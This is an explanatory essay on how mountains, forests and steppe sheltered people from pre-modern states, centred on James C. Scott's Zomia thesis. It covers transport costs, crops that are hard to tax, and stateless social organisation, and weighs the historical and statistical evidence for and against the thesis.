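# Mountains, forests and steppe as refuges from states and conquerors

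## What kept early states out of mountains, forests and steppe?

A refuge is a place where people live outside the control of a stronger power that would otherwise rule, tax, enslave or kill them. Mountains, forests, swamps and dry grassland have been refuges for most of recorded history. Hill farmers in Southeast Asia, people who had escaped from slavery in the Americas, herders on the Eurasian steppe and the mountain tribes of Morocco all lived for generations near governments that wanted their labour or obedience but did not get it. Some of them practised state evasion, choosing where and how to live so that a state could not tax, conscript or command them. Others may have lived where no state had yet arrived, and historians disagree about which groups were evading states. Many of the obstacles to collecting taxes in these places arose from the cost of moving food.

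### What rulers wanted

A pre-modern state depended on grain and people. Grain fed the court, its craftsmen and its soldiers. The villagers who grew it also owed the state compulsory unpaid labour, known as corvée, and made up the army in wartime. Where subjects were scarce, rulers fought wars to capture more. In *The Art of Not Being Governed*, a history of the Southeast Asian uplands, James C. Scott (2009) puts the region's population density in 1600 at one-seventh of China's. Land was so plentiful that it was worth little without people to farm it. Siamese officials had titles such as Kun Pan, "Lord of a Thousand Men", whereas European dukes took their titles from places. Victorious armies marched captives home by the tens of thousands and resettled them around the capital. In an excerpt from the book in the journal of the Berlin arts centre HKW, Scott calls these captives the "working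 capital of any successful state".

None of this worked with a scattered or moving population. A king could not feed a capital from farms a month away, or raise an army from people his officers had to find one hamlet at a time. Irrigated rice suited him because it supports roughly ten times as many people on the same land as swidden, in which farmers clear a plot, usually by fire, crop it for a few years and then move on while the land lies fallow. Irrigated fields also stay productive for a long time, and families who have spent generations building them are slow to leave.

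The king's officials also had to know what there was to take. Legibility is how easily a ruler can see who lives where, what they own and what they produce. Rice in a permanent field is legible because an official can walk past it before harvest and estimate the yield, which he cannot do with roots underground. Javanese rulers of the ninth and tenth centuries granted land on condition that recipients clear forest and turn shifting plots into permanent irrigated fields. Burmese edicts of 1598 and 1643 ordered soldiers to stay in their usual homes near the court and told palace guards to farm when off duty. Both the Burmese and the Thai crowns tattooed much of the male population to record each man's status.

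After a fire in Rangoon in 1810, officials ordered to make a new housing census left out 1,000 of the town's 2,500 houses. Scott takes this case from the historian William Koenig, who estimates that the Burmese crown lost between 10 and 40 percent of its revenue to this kind of concealment by its own officers. A king who could not get an honest count of a port town had little hope of getting one for hill hamlets that moved every few years.

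Kings made the heaviest demands on the subjects they could count, and were hurt most when those subjects left. In the late sixteenth century the king of Pegu, in lower Burma, lost the support of his outlying tributaries and turned on his core population, forcing monks into the army and executing deserters. Farmers left for the hills and for other kingdoms, or became private dependants of nobles. More of them left as he pressed harder, and by the end of the century his enemies had sacked the city. Scott's evidence here comes mostly from one region, and royal orders against flight are better evidence of how much rulers worried about it than of how many people left. Rulers outside Burma worried about it too. Scott notes the many decrees on runaway serfs in eighteenth-century Russia.

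### Friction of terrain and the price of a cartload

Scott calls the physical side of the problem "friction of terrain", meaning the extra time and cost that slopes, forest, swamp and distance add to movement, and therefore to governing. He adds that the idea is much less useful after 1945, because railways, all-weather roads, aircraft and telephones had reduced this friction. Before then, it most hindered the transport of bulky goods such as grain. ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), a series by the military historian Bret Devereaux, explains that before the railway, everything that could carry food also ate it, except boats.

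An illustrative calculation shows how quickly this bites. Suppose that a cart carries *L* kilograms of grain, that its team and driver eat *c* kilograms a day, and that it covers *v* kilometres a day. A trip over distance *d* and back takes 2*d*/*v* days, so the party eats 2*cd*/*v* kilograms on the way. If all of that comes out of the load, the share that reaches the destination is

share delivered = 1 − 2*cd*/(*vL*)

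A party carting 500 kg of food to a place 200 km away, and eating 10 kg of it a day, could deliver 60 percent of the load on the plain. At 20 km a day, the round trip would take 20 days and the party would eat 200 kg. In the hills, at 8 km a day, the round trip would take 50 days and the party would eat all 500 kg, leaving nothing to deliver.

The inputs are round but plausible numbers. ACOUP estimates that two horses and a driver need about 10 kg a day where the horses can graze, and double that where they cannot. Without grazing, the same cart on the plain delivers only 20 percent of its load. The load is large by Southeast Asian standards, since Scott gives 240 to 360 kg for a bullock cart. The hill speed is somewhat slow. Scott's best evidence for it is the journey of a British lieutenant, C. Ainslie, who crossed the eastern Shan states of Burma in January 1892, in the dry season, with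 a hundred military police and a train of pack mules. Ainslie averaged about 13 km a day over nine days, and covered barely 7 km on the worst day. At 13 km a day, the cart in the example would still deliver 38 percent of its load. However, Ainslie took no wheeled transport, presumably because the tracks were too narrow.

Historical figures for overland grain transport fall in the same range or below it. Scott estimates that a team of oxen eats the equivalent of its load within 250 km on flat ground. The formula gives a similar result for a smaller cart. With a 300 kg load, no grazing and 16 km of travel a day, the load is gone after 240 km, or 120 km out and 120 km back. A Han Chinese proverb advised against selling grain more than a thousand *li* (about 415 km) away. Scott thinks a state's control became weak beyond a radius of about 300 km, even with level ground and good roads. He also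 reports the anthropologist F. K. Lehman's estimate that precolonial states in the region were little more than 160 km across, which would put the border two and a half days' walk from the court. On that estimate, royal power ended well short of the distance grain could be carted, perhaps because officials and soldiers had to arrive in time to have an effect.

In the formula, the distance a cart can usefully travel is proportional to its speed, so the area it can reach is proportional to the square of its speed. Cutting the pace from 20 km a day to 8 therefore leaves the ruler with 16 percent of the area. Scott made a similar comparison for Mung Yang, a Shan town near the Chinese border, using an algorithm that estimates walking speed from slope. A walker there needs three days to cover a distance that would take a day and a half or two days on flat ground. If control follows ease of travel,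 a small state centred on the town would hold less than a third of the land it could hold on a plain.

Mules do better than carts on rough ground, so rulers could always get some supplies into the hills, but on a long trip the mules ate much of what they carried. By ACOUP's figures, a mule carries about 130 kg and eats 2.25 kg of barley a day if it can also graze. On a 200 km trip at Ainslie's pace, it would eat about 69 kg there and back and deliver 61 kg. A soldier needs about 1.36 kg of food a day, so a post of a hundred men would need about seventy mules constantly on the trail, even without allowing for rest days or the drivers' food. A ruler could justify this for a pass or a mine, but it was much harder to justify for a valley of scattered swidden farmers who paid him nothing.

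### Armies, rain and grass

An army could partly get around these limits by taking food from the villages it passed, and it had little choice. The historian Kenneth Chase, as reported by ACOUP, calculated how far thirty infantrymen could go if they found grass for their horses but no food for themselves. They could cover about 190 km without a wagon and twice that with one. They needed six wagons to reach about 640 km, and to double that distance they would have needed more wagons than men. Any long campaign therefore depended on farmland along the route with a crop worth seizing, and Burmese commanders chose their routes accordingly. Thinly settled forest and hill country had little food to seize, and it grew in small plots far apart.

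Rain made the roads impassable in much of mainland Southeast Asia from about May to October, and Burmese kings campaigned mainly between November and February. People in the hills who did not want to be governed could often wait for the rains to stop an army. Scott suggests that a map of the region's kingdoms should shrink each one to between a quarter and an eighth of its dry-season size during the wet months. That is a guess without measurements to support it, but colonial records show that rain also restricted a much better-equipped army. British troops set out in 1885 to clear rebels from Minbu, in upper Burma. The rains and the fevers that followed forced them back, and by the end of August they held only a narrow strip along the river.

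Unlike mountains and forests, most of the steppe is easy to walk across, but it lacks grain and, in many places, water. A soldier needs about three litres of water a day. If he has to carry it, the supplies he needs for each day rise from 1.36 kg to 4.36 kg, which sharply reduces his range. Horses bred in farming country made supply harder still, since each needed some 4.5 kg of feed a day on top of its grazing. The small ponies of the steppe could live on grass alone. Herders could therefore move freely over ground where a farmers' army began to run out of food as soon as it left its own fields.

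### Why water changes the result

Boats are an exception to the rule because wind or current moves them and the crew is small relative to the cargo. In the same formula, a river barge has an invented load of 50 tonnes and a crew that eats the same 10 kg a day. At 20 km a day over 200 km, the crew eats 0.4 percent of the cargo, compared with 40 percent for the cart party. According to one calculation that Scott cites, carriage by sea in thirteenth-century Europe cost 5 percent as much as carriage by land.

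Transport by water let a few ancient cities grow far beyond what their own countryside could feed. According to ACOUP's *Collections* (2019), the Roman state under Augustus supplied the capital with about 80 million kg of wheat a year, nearly all of it by sea. The cart in the example would need about 160,000 loads to match that, not counting feed for the draft animals. In mainland Southeast Asia, the major early kingdoms stood on or near navigable water, along the Irrawaddy, the Chao Phraya and the Red River, and beside the Tonle Sap lake. The Salween, which runs for much of its length through gorges that boats cannot navigate, had only one classical state, at its mouth.

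Distance on an ordinary map is therefore a bad guide to who ruled whom. Scott observes that towns 300 or 400 km apart across calm water were far more likely to share trade and customs than towns 30 km apart over mountains. Burmese kings governed the downriver towns rather than the Shan Hills, even though the hills were closer to their capitals, Ava and Mandalay, than some of those towns were.

### Left behind, or gone?

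An older tradition concluded from facts like these that mountain people had no history. Its most influential statement is a passage by the French historian Fernand Braudel (1972) in *The Mediterranean and the Mediterranean World in the Age of Philip II*, first published in French in 1949. *Do mountains kill states?* (Leadbetter and Sastrawan 2023) quotes the passage. Braudel called civilisations "an urban and lowland achievement" that can spread over great distances on flat land but are stopped by a rise of a few hundred metres. He wrote of the mountains that "their history is to have none", and attributed this mainly to thin population.

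In Braudel's account, upland people are those history did not reach. The passage leaves out people who knew the lowlands well and climbed to get away from them, although another part of the same book is headed "Mountain freedom". One early reviewer complained that "Braudel's mountains move his men, but never his men the mountains". Some facts also don't fit this account. Leadbetter and Sastrawan describe Mahendraparvata, a city with canals, dams and temples that the early Khmer empire built in the eighth century on top of the Kulen mountains in Cambodia. It covered more ground than any earlier urban site in the region. The Ifugao of the northern Philippines terraced steep slopes to grow irrigated rice. Friction of terrain made states in high country difficult to sustain and therefore uncommon, which is a weaker claim than Braudel's but better supported.

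The cart calculation also leaves open whether the people in these places chose to live there, since it shows only how hard a village was to reach. Scott argues that the hill peoples of Zomia, his name for the uplands of mainland Southeast Asia and southern China, descend largely from people who fled states. If he is right, Braudel was wrong to treat life outside the state as a given when it began as a choice.

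States might have been able to take these places even where doing so was very expensive. In 1951 the Chinese army occupied Tibet, and within six months its advance force in Lhasa was close to starving. The government shipped 3,000 tons of rice to Calcutta and sent it over the mountains by mule. It brought more food from the north with 26,000 camels, more than half of which died or were injured on the way. The army held Lhasa. Earlier rulers had fewer ships and camels, but they also had less reason to use them to take land that would never repay the expense. It is therefore hard to tell from the surviving record whether a king who stayed in his valley lacked the means or the motive to leave it.

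## What is the Zomia thesis?

The Zomia thesis is that the hill peoples of mainland Southeast Asia and southern China are mostly descendants of people who left valley states, and that their way of life developed to keep those states away. Scott set it out in *The Art of Not Being Governed* and applies it only to the period before about 1950. He took the region's name from someone else, and he insists that "there is not a single idea here that originates with me" and that he only connected what others had found.

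### One region, three maps

In 1997 the anthropologist Jean Michaud proposed studying these uplands as a single region, which he called the Southeast Asian Massif. Most researchers worked on one people within one country, although many of these peoples live on both sides of a border. In *Editorial*, the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, Michaud (2010) credits the name to Lim Joo Jock's book on the region's strategic geography. He says he didn't define the region until 2006, when he needed borders for a historical dictionary.

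The Dutch social scientist Willem van Schendel (2002), in *Geographies of knowing, geographies of ignorance*, coined the word "Zomia" for a larger area. He objected to how universities had divided up Asia after the Second World War. He picked out four settlements in the eastern Himalayas, each about 50 km from the next, that fell into four different academic regions: East, Southeast, South and Central Asia. Few scholars specialised in the mountains where these regions met. The area had no important state to build a career on, and during the Cold War it lay across the line between communist and capitalist governments.

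Van Schendel coined the name Zomia from *zomi*, a word for highlander in several related languages of the borderland between Burma, India and Bangladesh. According to Michaud, no highland society outside the Chin Hills uses it. He compares the choice to naming all of the Rocky Mountains with a word used by one people in the eastern Yukon.

Van Schendel's Zomia stretched from Kashmir and Tibet to Vietnam, and in 2007 he tentatively extended it to Afghanistan and parts of Central Asia. Scott took the name but drew borders much closer to Michaud's. His Zomia is nearly all the land above about 300 metres between the Central Highlands of Vietnam and northeastern India. It covers parts of Vietnam, Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and Burma, as well as Yunnan, Guizhou, Guangxi and part of Sichuan in China. He puts its area at 2.5 million square kilometres and its minority population at about 100 million.

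The smaller map suits Scott's argument, because he could hardly have called a region that included Tibet "relatively stateless". Michaud had left Tibet out of the Massif because it had a centralised government, a common religion and its own imperial past. Some states did arise within Scott's borders, among them Nan Chao in Yunnan, which fought off Tang Chinese armies and for a time held the capital of Sichuan. Scott treats these states as exceptions. Van Schendel, who did not claim that the hills had always lacked states, had listed Nan Chao as evidence that Zomia was once a centre of state formation.

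The thesis depends on whether a ruler could gather a lot of grain in one place, and the 300-metre line is only a rough guide to that. In the Andes, most of the good farmland is high up, so the Inca state was in the mountains and the people who resisted it lived in the wet forests below.

### From rice kingdom to shatter zone

Scott starts from a shortage of people, which led valley kings to fight for captives. He holds that every precolonial state in Southeast Asia was a slaving state, and that most subjects of the early kingdoms were probably slaves, captives or their descendants. Subjects owed taxes and labour, and they lived where enemy armies were most likely to come. Crowding people and animals together spread disease, and dependence on a single grain made famine more likely. A family that wanted to leave could usually find land to farm elsewhere.

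There is good evidence that many people did flee from states. Father Sangermano, a priest who wrote about Burma around 1800, recalled that houses lined every bend of the Irrawaddy when he first arrived. By the time he left, he saw very few villages along the river, which he blamed on constant levies of men and money. The colonial *Gazetteer of Upper Burma and the Shan States* has short entries on thousands of settlements. Villagers repeatedly told its compilers that their community was new or only a few generations old, and that its founders had come from elsewhere, usually to escape war or oppression.

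However, Scott acknowledges that much of this movement was between lowland districts, so the *Gazetteer* is better evidence that farmers moved often than that they moved uphill. A clearer case is Möng Hkawn, a valley town in the upper Chindwin basin of Burma. When the Burmese army invaded Assam in the early nineteenth century, it demanded recruits and taxes from the town. The Shan inhabitants fled to remote side valleys, and the Kachin went into the mountains.

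Scott gives most of the blame to China, whose state was much older and larger than those of the Burmese and Thai. As it expanded south from the Yangzi, people in its path could submit and gradually become Chinese, rebel, or leave. Many rebelled first and left when they lost. Scott owes this part of the argument largely to Owen Lattimore, a historian of China's northern frontier. Lattimore held that an expanding society can create a new kind of society beyond its borders from the people it pushes out. He thought herding on the steppe began after farming and drew in farmers who had broken away from their villages. Scott looked for something similar in China's southwest.

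Scott's main numerical evidence is a count of uprisings by province, which the geographer Herold Wiens took from a Chinese encyclopedia. In Guangxi the count rose from 5 under the Yuan dynasty (1280–1367) to 218 under the Ming (1368–1644). The Ming period was about three times as long, so the yearly rate rose about fourteenfold. In Guizhou the count rose from none to 91. The timing fits Scott's account, since the Ming sent some 300,000 soldiers and military colonists into the southwest in the late fourteenth century. Another three million Han Chinese settlers and soldiers followed between 1700 and 1850. But the count only shows where people fought the Chinese state. It doesn't measure how many of them then moved to the hills. Better record-keeping may also account for some of the rise.

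Scott calls the hills that received these people a "shatter zone", a place where the remnants of societies broken up by states and wars gathered over many centuries. Shatter zones are hard to reach and have an unusual number of languages and cultures. Newcomers who were stronger than the people already there took the valley floor and pushed them uphill, while weaker newcomers took whatever land was left, often higher up.

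In southwest Yunnan, for example, some Mon live below 1,500 metres and Tai live in upland basins up to 1,700 metres. Miao and Yao live higher, and the Akha live near the crests at about 1,800 metres. Scott presumes from this that the Akha were the weakest group in the area. He also takes a more peaceful possible explanation from the anthropologist Edmund Leach, that each group may have settled at the height that suited the crops it knew how to grow.

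Leach had more influence on the next step, in which refugees and earlier residents formed new peoples. His 1954 study of highland Burma described Kachin communities that shifted, as circumstances changed, between an egalitarian order based on kinship and a more centralised one modelled on their Shan neighbours. Colonial officials who tried to list the hill tribes also found hamlets where several "peoples" lived side by side, and groups that had changed their ethnic identity within a generation.

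Scott concludes that ethnic labels often indicated whether a group was under state rule and were a poor guide to its ancestry. Chinese officials called frontier peoples under their rule "cooked" and those outside it "raw". When a cooked district rebelled successfully, officials classed its people as raw again, although their customs had not changed. Chinese settlers, deserters and traders also went to live among frontier peoples and adopted their customs. People moved in the other direction too, so a group might leave one state, join another, and be outside any state again a century or two later.

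### The Hmong

The Hmong are one of the peoples the Chinese call Miao. Scott takes most of their history from Wiens. Between 403 and 610, people the Chinese called "Miao-Man" rebelled more than forty times and threatened Chinese-held valleys north of the Yangzi. They had their own gentry, but at some point Chinese forces broke them up, and those who did not become Chinese scattered and lost their nobility. Wiens believed that the ancestors of today's hill tribes had farmed lowland plains as well as hills, and came to live only in the hills much later.

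If those rebels were ancestors of the Hmong, the story fits the thesis very well. However, "Miao" later became a Chinese word for almost any frontier people without a ruler. Scott warns that a group called Miao in the fifteenth century may have no connection with one called Miao in the eighteenth, and the link to the sixth century is even weaker.

The later evidence is much better. The Ming and Qing dynasties campaigned against the Miao almost constantly for five hundred years. After uprisings in 1698, 1732 and 1794, and especially the one that began in Guizhou in 1855, Qing armies drove them across southwest China and into the mountains of mainland Southeast Asia. Most Hmong there settled between 1,000 and 1,800 metres and grew maize, millet and opium poppies, although some planted irrigated rice lower down.

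Michaud's history of two of these crops complicates the story. Maize comes from the Americas and reached Asia only in the sixteenth century. It grows on poor, steep land without irrigation, so it helped hill farmers live high up, but it also helped Han farmers follow them there. The Han influx was one cause of conflict, along with heavy taxes.

After losing the first Opium War, China had to open its market to foreign traders, and its government encouraged farmers in the southwestern mountains to grow poppies and sell it the raw opium. British and French buyers wanted the opium too. Michaud thinks the struggle to control this trade at least partly caused the revolts of the later nineteenth century and the migrations that followed. The Hmong who moved south in those years were escaping from armies, but they came from a region that was already growing a cash crop for states. This is compatible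 with Scott's view that hill people traded willingly with valley states while refusing to be their subjects.

### Three claims of different strength

Scott's wording varies, and the thesis can mean at least three things. The weakest version is that some hill people descend from refugees. A stronger version is that most of them do. The strongest is that hill people adopted their way of life to evade states.

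There is little doubt that some hill people descend from refugees. There are many Chinese records, from 1368 onwards, of campaigns in the southwest and the flight they caused. The Hmong migrations and the flight from Möng Hkawn are both examples. Michaud, whom Scott quotes, thinks it "probably fair to say" that aggression by stronger neighbours was at least partly why highlanders left China over the past five centuries.

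Scott does not have the figures needed to show that most hill people descend from refugees, such as how many people already lived in the hills, how many arrived, and which families grew. He believes that refugees and their descendants gradually came to outnumber the earlier population, but he describes the documents from before 1500 as "somewhat speculative", and by his account people had by then been fleeing for well over a thousand years. He is more careful in his introduction than in his preface, and writes there that "many, perhaps most" people on the ungoverned margins are not remnants of an older society. He also cites the anthropologist Magnus Fiskesjö, who distinguishes peoples such as the Wa, who had long lived in the hills, from later arrivals such as the Lahu, Akha and Hmong.

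Another difficulty is that the thesis covers two thousand years, or about eighty generations. After so many generations of intermarriage, almost everyone in the hills probably has at least one ancestor who ran away from a king, and many people in the valleys probably have one who came down from the hills. The claim is therefore interesting only if refugees account for a large share of the hill population's ancestry, and lists of revolts cannot show that.

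Historians can make a stronger case for smaller areas. Robert Hefner traced about 250 years of arrivals in the Tengger highlands of Java. Some came after the last major Hindu-Buddhist kingdom on the island fell in the early sixteenth century. Others came later to escape slave raids by the kingdom of Mataram, or after a failed revolt in the 1670s. The highlanders kept a Hindu priesthood on an island that had become Muslim, and each year they throw offerings into a volcano in memory of their escape. Scott has no evidence this complete for any comparable part of Zomia.

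The claim about motives needs a different kind of evidence. Scott writes that hill people's farming, social organisation and much of their culture are "purposefully crafted" to keep them out of states and stop states from forming among them. He calls them "barbarians by design". *Zomia (2010)*, a commentary on the book, likewise describes highland cultures as "more or less deliberately shaped" to escape the state's grasp. In the preface, Scott says only that these practices "can be read as" strategic, a much weaker claim. Swidden farming may hinder a tax collector even if the farmer chose it because land was steep and plentiful.

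Scott's main model here is the French anthropologist Pierre Clastres, who published *Society Against the State* in 1974. Clastres argued that many South American peoples whom Europeans took to be primitive had once farmed in permanent villages, and that they gave up that life after the European conquest, when disease killed much of the population and colonists demanded forced labour. He also thought such societies were organised to prevent anyone from gaining a ruler's power. If a people is known to have changed its way of life under pressure from a state, that is much better evidence of evasion than present customs that would hinder tax collection.

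People fleeing the same state could live very differently. The anthropologist Felix Keesing argued that the mountain peoples of northern Luzon, in the Philippines, were mostly lowlanders who had fled Spanish rule. Most of them turned to swidden or foraging, as Scott's argument would predict, but the Ifugao kept growing irrigated rice on terraces.

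## How can farming and social organisation keep a state away?

The people who fled Spanish rule into the mountains of Luzon took up several kinds of farming, some much harder to tax than others. Scott calls crops and methods that are hard for a state to find, count or seize "escape agriculture". He sees small communities and weak chiefs as similar defences. There is much better evidence that these practices hindered states than that people adopted them for that purpose.

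### What a tax collector wants in a crop

Irrigated rice is easy to tax. Neighbours share water and labour, so a whole district plants, transplants and harvests at the same time, and an official or an army knows when to come. A family that leaves before the harvest loses its crop, and afterwards most of the year's food sits in granaries.

Cassava, a shrub from the Americas with a starchy root, is close to the opposite. Farmers can plant it, go away, and dig it up at almost any time in the second or third year. Fire destroys only the part above ground. It tolerates drought and very poor soil, and Scott ranks it first among crops for food produced per unit of labour. It is also hard to transport. The economists Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021) point out in *The Origin of the State* that cassava rots soon after harvest and that roots and tubers are about 70 percent water. Farmers can turn cassava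 into flour that keeps, but the flour is easier to steal. In Malawi, some women, particularly single women, prefer bitter, toxic varieties that take much more work to process, because thieves prefer the other kind.

| Crop | Can an official see the food? | Does it ripen all at once? | Does it store and travel well? | Does it tie people to a field? | Can it wait in the ground? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
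| Irrigated rice | Yes, in permanent fields | Yes | Yes | Strongly | No |
| Upland maize | Yes, but often in small mixed plots | Yes, within a plot | Yes, once dried | Weakly | No |
| Taro | Only the leaves | No, farmers can plant it at any time | Poorly | Somewhat, as it needs wet, fertile soil | Yes |
| Potato | Only the leaves | Mostly | For some months, but it is heavy | Weakly | For a while |
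| Cassava | Only stems and leaves | No | Poorly, except as flour | Very weakly | Yes, for a year or more |

Scott writes that farmers can leave ripe roots and tubers in the ground for up to two years, which is plausible for cassava but too long for potatoes. Even a few months could be enough to outlast an army. Mayshar and colleagues quote the historian William McNeill, who describes how villagers along the Spanish army's route during the Dutch wars of 1557–1609 found they could survive requisitioning by digging up potatoes only as they needed them. Foraging parties would not dig while there was grain in the barns. These villagers were subjects of a state, and rulers could also benefit from this protection. Frederick II of Prussia promoted the potato vigorously, and McNeill thinks it helped his kingdom survive invasion.

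Scholars disagree about whether maize helps people escape states. Scott calls it nearly ideal as an escape grain, although it stores well and a collector can carry it off like other grains. Its advantage is that it grows at higher altitudes than hill rice. Hill rice generally fails above 1,000 metres and the opium poppy thrives only above 900, so Hmong farmers who relied on these two crops would have had a band of about 100 metres to live in. Scott estimates that maize let them move another 300 metres up. Mayshar and colleagues count maize among the crops that build states. In the seventeenth century a leader of the Bushong, in the Congo basin, promoted maize farming and turned a tribal society into a kingdom. The Lele, who lived across the river in the same environment, avoided growing cereals and had no such ruler. Maize probably helped people escape only where it let them move out of a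 state's reach.

Some of the most direct evidence that farmers chose crops to evade the state comes from farmers living under state rule. In the 1980s many Burmese peasants secretly planted sweet potatoes, which the military government had banned, because the crops it recommended kept failing and it bought them at prices so low they amounted to confiscation. During China's Great Leap Forward, one village leader told his neighbours to plant turnips because the state did not tax or confiscate them. The village escaped the starvation that struck others nearby.

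These examples are modern, and so are most of the crops in them. Cassava, potatoes, sweet potatoes and maize reached Asia from the Americas only after 1500, about three-quarters of the way through the two thousand years that Scott writes about. Before then, hill farmers had taro, yams, millet, buckwheat and a few other hardy crops. People in swamps had the sago palm, whose trunk yields starch, but it does not grow above 900 metres. Taro and yams could also be left in the ground until needed, so escape agriculture was possible, but it was harder and worked in fewer places. Steel blades may also have made forest much easier to clear. Scott accepts in a footnote that if both changes mattered as much as some scholars think, modern swidden is a poor guide to the older kind.

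### Swidden as a scattered food supply

Swidden, or shifting cultivation, spreads a family's food over several plots and many months. Swidden farmers commonly tend sixty or more kinds of plant, which ripen at different times, and nearly all also hunt, fish and gather in the forest. A collector would have to visit each plot repeatedly to take a useful share. The colonial official J. G. Scott, who compiled the *Gazetteer of Upper Burma*, wrote that Shan officials would have thought it a waste of energy even to count the hill people's houses. Farmers who fled a raid could return soon afterwards, because some of their food was still underground or not yet ripe.

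The political scientist Scott calls these obstacles the "friction of appropriation", and he claims that the choice of swidden was "preeminently a political choice". A simple comparison helps to test this. Let *w* be the food that a day's work on irrigated rice produces, *s* the food from a day's work on swidden, and *t* the share of the rice that the ruler takes. If swidden goes untaxed, a family eats better from it when

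*s* > (1 − *t*)*w*

If irrigated rice returned 25 percent more food per day of work than swidden, swidden would be the better choice once the ruler took more than 20 percent of the harvest. However, Scott also says that swidden typically produced more food per day of work than irrigated rice where land was plentiful, as it was in most of mainland Southeast Asia. If so, a family there would have preferred swidden even without a tax. Scott's labour argument therefore weakens his political one, because the more labour swidden saved, the less politics is needed to explain why people chose it.

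Irrigation also took more labour on steep land. Where water was unreliable as well, irrigated rice could require too much labour to be practical, so swidden may have been the sensible way to farm a poor slope. Some hill peoples, such as the Hani of northern Vietnam, did build irrigated terraces, so slope alone did not determine how people farmed. Terraces could also serve for defence. The Dogon of West Africa fled to rocky hills and carried soil up by the basket to make permanent fields, where they could live close together. They spread out and went back to swidden only once the danger of attack had passed.

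Cases where people changed how they farmed are more useful. In the early nineteenth century, rice growers in the core of the Burmese kingdom turned to swidden in large numbers while King Bodawpaya was demanding heavy taxes and labour for his wars and pagodas. These were lowland Burmans, so neither custom nor steep land explains the change. But in another chapter Scott attributes the same movement to the famine of 1805–1813, and the two causes are hard to separate. The Punan Lusong of Sarawak, in Borneo, are a clearer example. They had begun to grow rice before 1940, returned to foraging and swidden when the Japanese invaded, and did not take up fixed farming again until 1961.

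### The hiding villages of the Karen

The best-documented and most extreme case comes from the 1990s, when the Burmese army was fighting insurgents in the country of the Karen, a people of Burma's eastern borderlands. Scott's account relies on 1997 and 2000 reports by the Karen Human Rights Group, which records villagers' testimony. The army called a village a "peace village" if its headman had agreed to supply free labour and not to help the insurgents. It often moved these villages to the edge of a military camp. Soldiers registered the inhabitants, gave them identity cards and assessed their fields, betel nut trees and cardamom bushes for tax. In 1998 the army merged seven villages into two, and a resident told the group that this made it easy to seize people as porters.

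Those who ran formed what the army called "hiding villages". They went upstream and uphill, and if soldiers followed they went further. An ordinary village in the area might have had 15 to 25 households, but a hiding village seldom had more than seven. Under pressure it broke up into single families. They hid rice in small lots and gathered roots and leaves in the forest. People who stayed longer cleared many tiny plots for maize, cassava and sweet potatoes, choosing crops that needed little care and could not easily be destroyed by soldiers.

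Families gave up most schooling, trade and religious ceremonies, and some eventually risked the walk to refugee camps in Thailand. Scott thinks people can live this way only for a short time. A very small group cannot defend itself against slave raiders or share the risk of illness and crop failure, and birds and animals do more damage to a field that stands alone.

An advocacy group chose whom to interview, so its reports cannot show how many people hid or how many of them were caught by soldiers. The reports are still better evidence of motive than anything Scott has for earlier centuries, because the villagers themselves said why they had scattered and why they grew what they did. But the evidence dates from well after 1950, where Scott ends his thesis, and it comes from people who were fleeing for their lives. He sees their methods as an extreme form of what hill peoples had done for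 centuries. That is possible, but people fleeing soldiers would probably scatter and hide their food even if earlier generations had not.

### Does grain produce rulers?

Mayshar and colleagues tested the link between crops and states on a much larger scale in a 2022 paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*. They argue that the rise of states depended on whether a ruler could take the food, whereas an older theory holds that states arose because farming produced enough surplus to feed rulers. A society could grow plenty of cassava and still have no state, because nobody could store the crop or carry it to a capital.

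Their main data come from the *Ethnographic Atlas*, the anthropologist George Murdock's compilation of information on pre-industrial societies. They used 1,248 of these societies, most of them observed in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The atlas sorts societies into five levels, from those with no authority above the local community, through small and large chiefdoms, to states and large states. Societies that lived mainly on cereals ranked, on average, 0.70 of a level higher than the others.

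That average does not show that grain caused hierarchy, because a ruler can also make people grow grain, as the Javanese kings did. The economists therefore used climate to predict which crops a society would grow. For each society, they used modern estimates of what the land could yield without irrigation or much other input to calculate how many more calories per hectare the best cereal would produce than the best root or tuber. A ruler cannot change that figure. When it rose by one standard deviation, the probability that a society lived mainly on cereals rose by about 20 percent. They then compared hierarchy across societies using only the differences in crops that climate predicted. On this estimate, growing cereals raised a society's hierarchy by slightly more than one level, for example from a large chiefdom to a state. The land's general productivity had no significant effect once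 they allowed for cereals.

The method works only if a climate that favours cereals affects hierarchy solely through the crop. Disease is one reason to doubt this, since the tropics have both more root crops and more disease. The effect remained, though somewhat smaller, after controlling for temperature, rainfall, latitude and many other factors. The evidence on taxation itself is weaker. Growing cereals raised the tax burden by about one point on a scale from zero to two, but the data covered only 56 societies, and the researchers advise caution.

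The same study also examines the effect of crops crossing the Atlantic after 1492, using data for 151 present-day countries between 1000 and 1950. On an index from zero to one, where one means a government above the tribal level, a one-standard-deviation increase in cereal advantage raised the score by 0.19. The analysis compares each country with its own past, which removes the influence of fixed features such as mountains. However, most of the effect appeared in the sixteenth century, while the study dates the adoption of American crops in Europe and Africa to the seventeenth. Old World grains reached the Americas sooner, but they arrived with European conquerors. Leaving out the periods when countries were colonies or protectorates reduced the estimate by about a third, but it remained statistically significant.

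The study supports Scott's view that grain, unlike roots, helped rulers. It provides almost no evidence about deliberate evasion, because its method excludes the relevant cases. If farmers on good rice land planted cassava to avoid the king, climate would not have predicted their crop, so the estimate would not count their decision. The results would look the same if nobody had fled a state and people in some regions had grown what did well there. In the New Guinea highlands, sweet potatoes arrived in the seventeenth century and led to more people and pigs but no larger political units, and there was no state nearby to escape. Many hill farmers in Zomia also grew dry rice, millet or maize, so they would count as cereal growers in the study, and its averages can't explain why they had no states.

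### Villages without a useful chief

A government that wants to rule a hill people easily needs a local leader to give orders to. Britain's chief commissioner in Burma from 1887 to 1890 reported that his forces had to take the Kachin and Palaung country "hill by hill" because its people had never obeyed any central authority. He could not negotiate with the Chin as a whole, since they had no government above a village or a small group of villages. The British then tried to create a chief in one Chin area and helped him hold lavish feasts, which gave people status there. A new religious movement soon rejected community feasts but kept individual ones, and it won over more than a quarter of the Chin in that district.

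The Lisu of northern Thailand appointed a headman to satisfy lowland officials, but always chose someone with no real power in the village. Ethnographers have also recorded many Lisu stories about headmen murdered by their own people. These stories could discourage ambitious men even if they were untrue.

Villages that split easily caused governments similar trouble. Anthony Walker described a Red Lahu village as a set of households that found it convenient, for the time being, to live together under one headman. Hill Karen settlements would move because of a demand for tribute or an overbearing headman, but also because of an illness, a bad omen or a dream. This variety of reasons counts against the idea that people designed this way of life to escape the state, since being able to leave was useful in all sorts of quarrels and misfortunes.

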